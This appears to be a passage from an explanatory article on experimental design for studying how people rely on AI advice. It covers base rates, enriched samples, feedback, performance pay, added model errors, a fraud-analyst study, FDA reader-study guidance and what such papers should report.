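Running arms at several base rates shows directly whether people change their behaviour, but the lowest base rate tested needs to be low enough. In the digital readings, specificity was 30 points lower in the 11% study than in the trial, and another eight points lower in the 46% study. Extrapolating from the two laboratory studies to the trial's lower base rate would have missed most of the difference. A team that can run only one extra arm should set its base rate as close to the real one as possible.

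The arms also need the same mix of easy and hard negatives. In their other two studies, Gallas and colleagues used negatives that had nearly all looked suspicious in the trial. At a prevalence of about 26%, this lowered specificity for digital images from 59% to 41% and AUC from 0.72 to 0.65, more than any change in prevalence did in the laboratory.

Inserting test cases into real work, as Evans and colleagues did in Boston, preserves the pace, stakes and expectations of the job. It doesn't reduce the number of cases needed, but radiologists would be reading most of them anyway. For example, adding 100 cancers to a workload with a natural rate of 0.5% while keeping the overall rate at 1% takes about 19,800 ordinary cases. Researchers also know the correct answer for each test case immediately. If they randomly choose which test cases come with the model's advice, they can measure the effect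 of that advice where positives are rare. The practical obstacles are getting consent and making sure that no real appointments are booked for fictitious patients.

Another method predicts results from how people respond to each score. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 online participants whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI's calibrated probability. The researchers measured how often people were right at each probability, then averaged those figures over different mixes of cases and advice:

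predicted accuracy = sum over all scores of (share of cases with that score × accuracy at that score)

The researchers tested five arrangements on new participants, including one with no AI information and one where the AI gave only three levels of probability. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Most reweighting has weaker evidence behind it, but the shift in base rate here was mild. About 65% of all statements were true, compared with 57% in the most different set that participants judged, and participants were told this. The method also assumes that people's accuracy at a given score doesn't depend on which other cases they see. The low-prevalence effect is a reason to doubt this assumption when positives become very rare.

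### What participants expect

If researchers don't state the base rate, participants must guess it. Professionals may assume the rate they know from work, and lay people may assume that half the cases are positive. Stating the true share of positive cases in the study gives everyone the same starting point, though it also encourages them to adjust their decisions to that share. Telling participants that an enriched set has the clinic's rate would be false, and they might notice. There is very little research on whether concealing the rate works better. On balance, researchers should state the true share, which works best in a study arm where that share is close to the clinic's rate.

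A recall limit copied from the clinic can be too strict for an experiment in which cancer is more common. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, readers recalled a median of 25% of women when there was no limit. When the researchers limited them to 10%, the recommended rate for first screenings in Australia, median sensitivity fell from 80% to 55% and specificity rose from 81% to 95%. These figures imply that about one case in ten had cancer, so even a perfect reader would have used the whole quota on cancers. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the same quota allows 20 recalls per cancer.

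Researchers can also ask participants what share of cases they expect to be positive, once before the first case and again after the last. This takes seconds and helps distinguish people who misjudged the base rate from people who misused the advice. The answers show whether participants hold the prior that researchers assume when comparing them with a rational decision-maker. Because the question may make people think about the base rate more than they otherwise would, it is safer to ask only a random half of participants before the first case.

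### Feedback and practice

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave feedback after every case. Most real users get much less, so an experiment about them should withhold or delay feedback as their work does. Feedback can also be one-sided. A shop that approves a fraudulent order will hear from the cardholder, but it may never learn that an order it declined was legitimate. An experiment could copy this by revealing outcomes only for approved orders.

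Participants still need practice. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, recommend training readers on the device before the test so that learning during it affects the result less. People can carry a decision criterion over from practice, so the practice cases should have the base rate that researchers want participants to expect.

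### How many model errors to include

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, illustrate the drawback of adding errors. They asked online workers to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a model that was 86% accurate, but chose 18 reviews so that the model was wrong about nine. The workers didn't know either figure. When the model is wrong half the time, workers can't change their accuracy simply by following it more often.

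In this study, workers changed 11.6% of their answers under flat pay and 16.3% when their pay depended on performance, but accuracy stayed at 48–49%. If the reviews had instead been a random sample, with first answers right half the time and every change towards the model's answer, the same increase in changed answers would have raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

A safer plan is to use a random sample of the model's output for the main result and add a separate block with extra errors afterwards. The second block measures how much harm an error does, which researchers can then multiply by the real error rate. Because this block comes last, its extra errors don't lead participants to distrust the model during the main part.

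### Paying for performance

Paying the same amount for every right answer works for a balanced set, but at a base rate of 1% a participant who always says "no" earns 99% of the maximum. Pay should therefore reflect the harm of each error. For example, a miss could cost a participant 20 cents and a false alarm one cent. For probability estimates, researchers can base pay on a proper scoring rule.

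Haduong and Smith tested whether money can create pressure. In their first experiment, 40 workers received flat pay and another 45 could lose part of a bonus with each error. Each error took 80 cents from a two-dollar bonus in the "high stakes" block and ten cents from a one-dollar bonus in the "low stakes" block. In the high-stakes block, workers switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one more often than workers on flat pay did (a higher RAIR), and they resisted wrong advice about equally well. In the low-stakes block, they resisted wrong advice less well than workers on flat pay. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improves reliance.

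The evidence for this is weak. The gain in RAIR was statistically significant but very small, with an effect size of 0.02 on a scale that runs to 1, and the workers were no more accurate than chance. Workers lost the whole high-stakes bonus after three errors, so a person guessing on eight reviews had only a one in seven chance of keeping any of it. In a second experiment, where the model's explanation highlighted the words behind its answer, the gain was not significant. Workers who could earn a bonus also resisted wrong advice less well than those on flat pay, and this difference was significant in the low-stakes block. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating task, a ten-cent bonus per right answer made no significant difference. Small payments can discourage careless answers, but there is no good evidence that they reproduce the pressure on someone who would be held responsible for missing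 a cancer.

### Fraud analysts at the real base rate

A fraud-detection study shows how much these choices can matter together. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues with the same three professional analysts. The analysts reviewed online orders that a shop's model had rated too risky to approve automatically but not risky enough to decline automatically.

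The earlier study resampled the orders so that half were fraudulent, and judged the analysts by accuracy. The new study kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they do at work. It also used 500 orders per arm, up from 200 or 300.

Its main measure was revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Declining an honest order cost 0.8 times its value, because the customer might give up on the purchase or stop using the shop. Approving a fraudulent one cost three times its value. Some arms added an explanation listing the six features that had influenced the score most.

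| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest orders declined | Revenue lost | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME explanation | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 |
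| With random explanation | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce lost revenue, because they mostly declined fewer honest orders and caught no more fraud. The explanations slowed analysts down without a significant benefit on any measure, although analysts reported more confidence with them. The arm with the highest accuracy also lost the most revenue. Approving every order would have been 85% accurate, better than any arm, but would have lost about 13% of revenue if fraudulent and honest orders were equally large.

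Jesus and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. Their analysts were much less accurate with the score than without it, and explanations recovered much of the loss. The base rate's effect on how accuracy is calculated can't explain this difference. Reweighting the new study's error rates to 50% fraud gives an accuracy of 65% without the score, 69% with it and 64–65% with the three genuine explanations, so the score would still have helped and the explanations would have looked harmful.

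Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected less fraud may have done worse on the balanced set. That is plausible, but neither study measured what the analysts expected, and the new one changed several things at once. Chance could also explain the result, since there were three analysts and the samples were small. The order of the arms could matter too, because analysts in the new study always worked without the score first and with explanations last.

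### What US regulators expect

The FDA's nonbinding guidance on software that marks suspicious areas describes what the agency wants from a reader study. It allows researchers to enrich the sample with diseased cases and with cases that are hard for clinicians. It advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. Many reliance experiments do this when they add model errors.

The agency recommends including a summary of the ROC curve, such as AUC, in the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. Researchers should calculate sensitivity and specificity from explicit decisions, such as whether to recall the patient, not from a cut-off applied to ratings later. In the control arm, the same clinicians should normally read cases as usual, without the software. If readers see the same cases in two sessions, the sessions should be at least four weeks apart.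 The statistical analysis should account for differences between readers as well as between cases, and the developer should specify it in advance.

The guidance says that correcting predictive values from an enriched study requires an outside estimate of prevalence. It also warns that sensitivity, specificity and even AUC can be biased if readers realise how common the disease is in the study and change how they read. Petrick and colleagues, who work at the agency, list the same three measures as unaffected by prevalence when a test set differs from practice only in its share of disease. That is true of software tested alone, but the guidance's warning applies when people read the cases. Petrick and colleagues also write that enriched reader studies aim to isolate the effect of the AI, not to measure clinicians' real-world performance. A developer who meets these expectations will have good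 evidence that the software helped in the study, but weaker evidence of how much it would help in a clinic.

### What a paper should report

Incomplete reporting can exclude a study from later reviews. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* left out sets with more than 10% cancers unless their results had been reweighted. To let others judge whether a result transfers, a paper should give:

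- the share of positives in the training data, in the study's cases and in the intended population, with a source for the last
- how the researchers chose the positives and negatives, and how hard both are compared with ordinary cases
- the model's threshold, how the researchers set it, and its misses and false flags in the study and in expected use
- what participants knew and believed about the base rate and the model's accuracy, and what practice, feedback and pay they received
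- the number of decisions for every combination of true answer, model's answer, first answer (if any) and final answer, separately for each arm
- the order of the arms, and whether the counts refer to people, images or parts of images
- the assumed harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, with results for other plausible values
- results reweighted to the intended base rate, with their uncertainty and any evidence that people would behave the same way there
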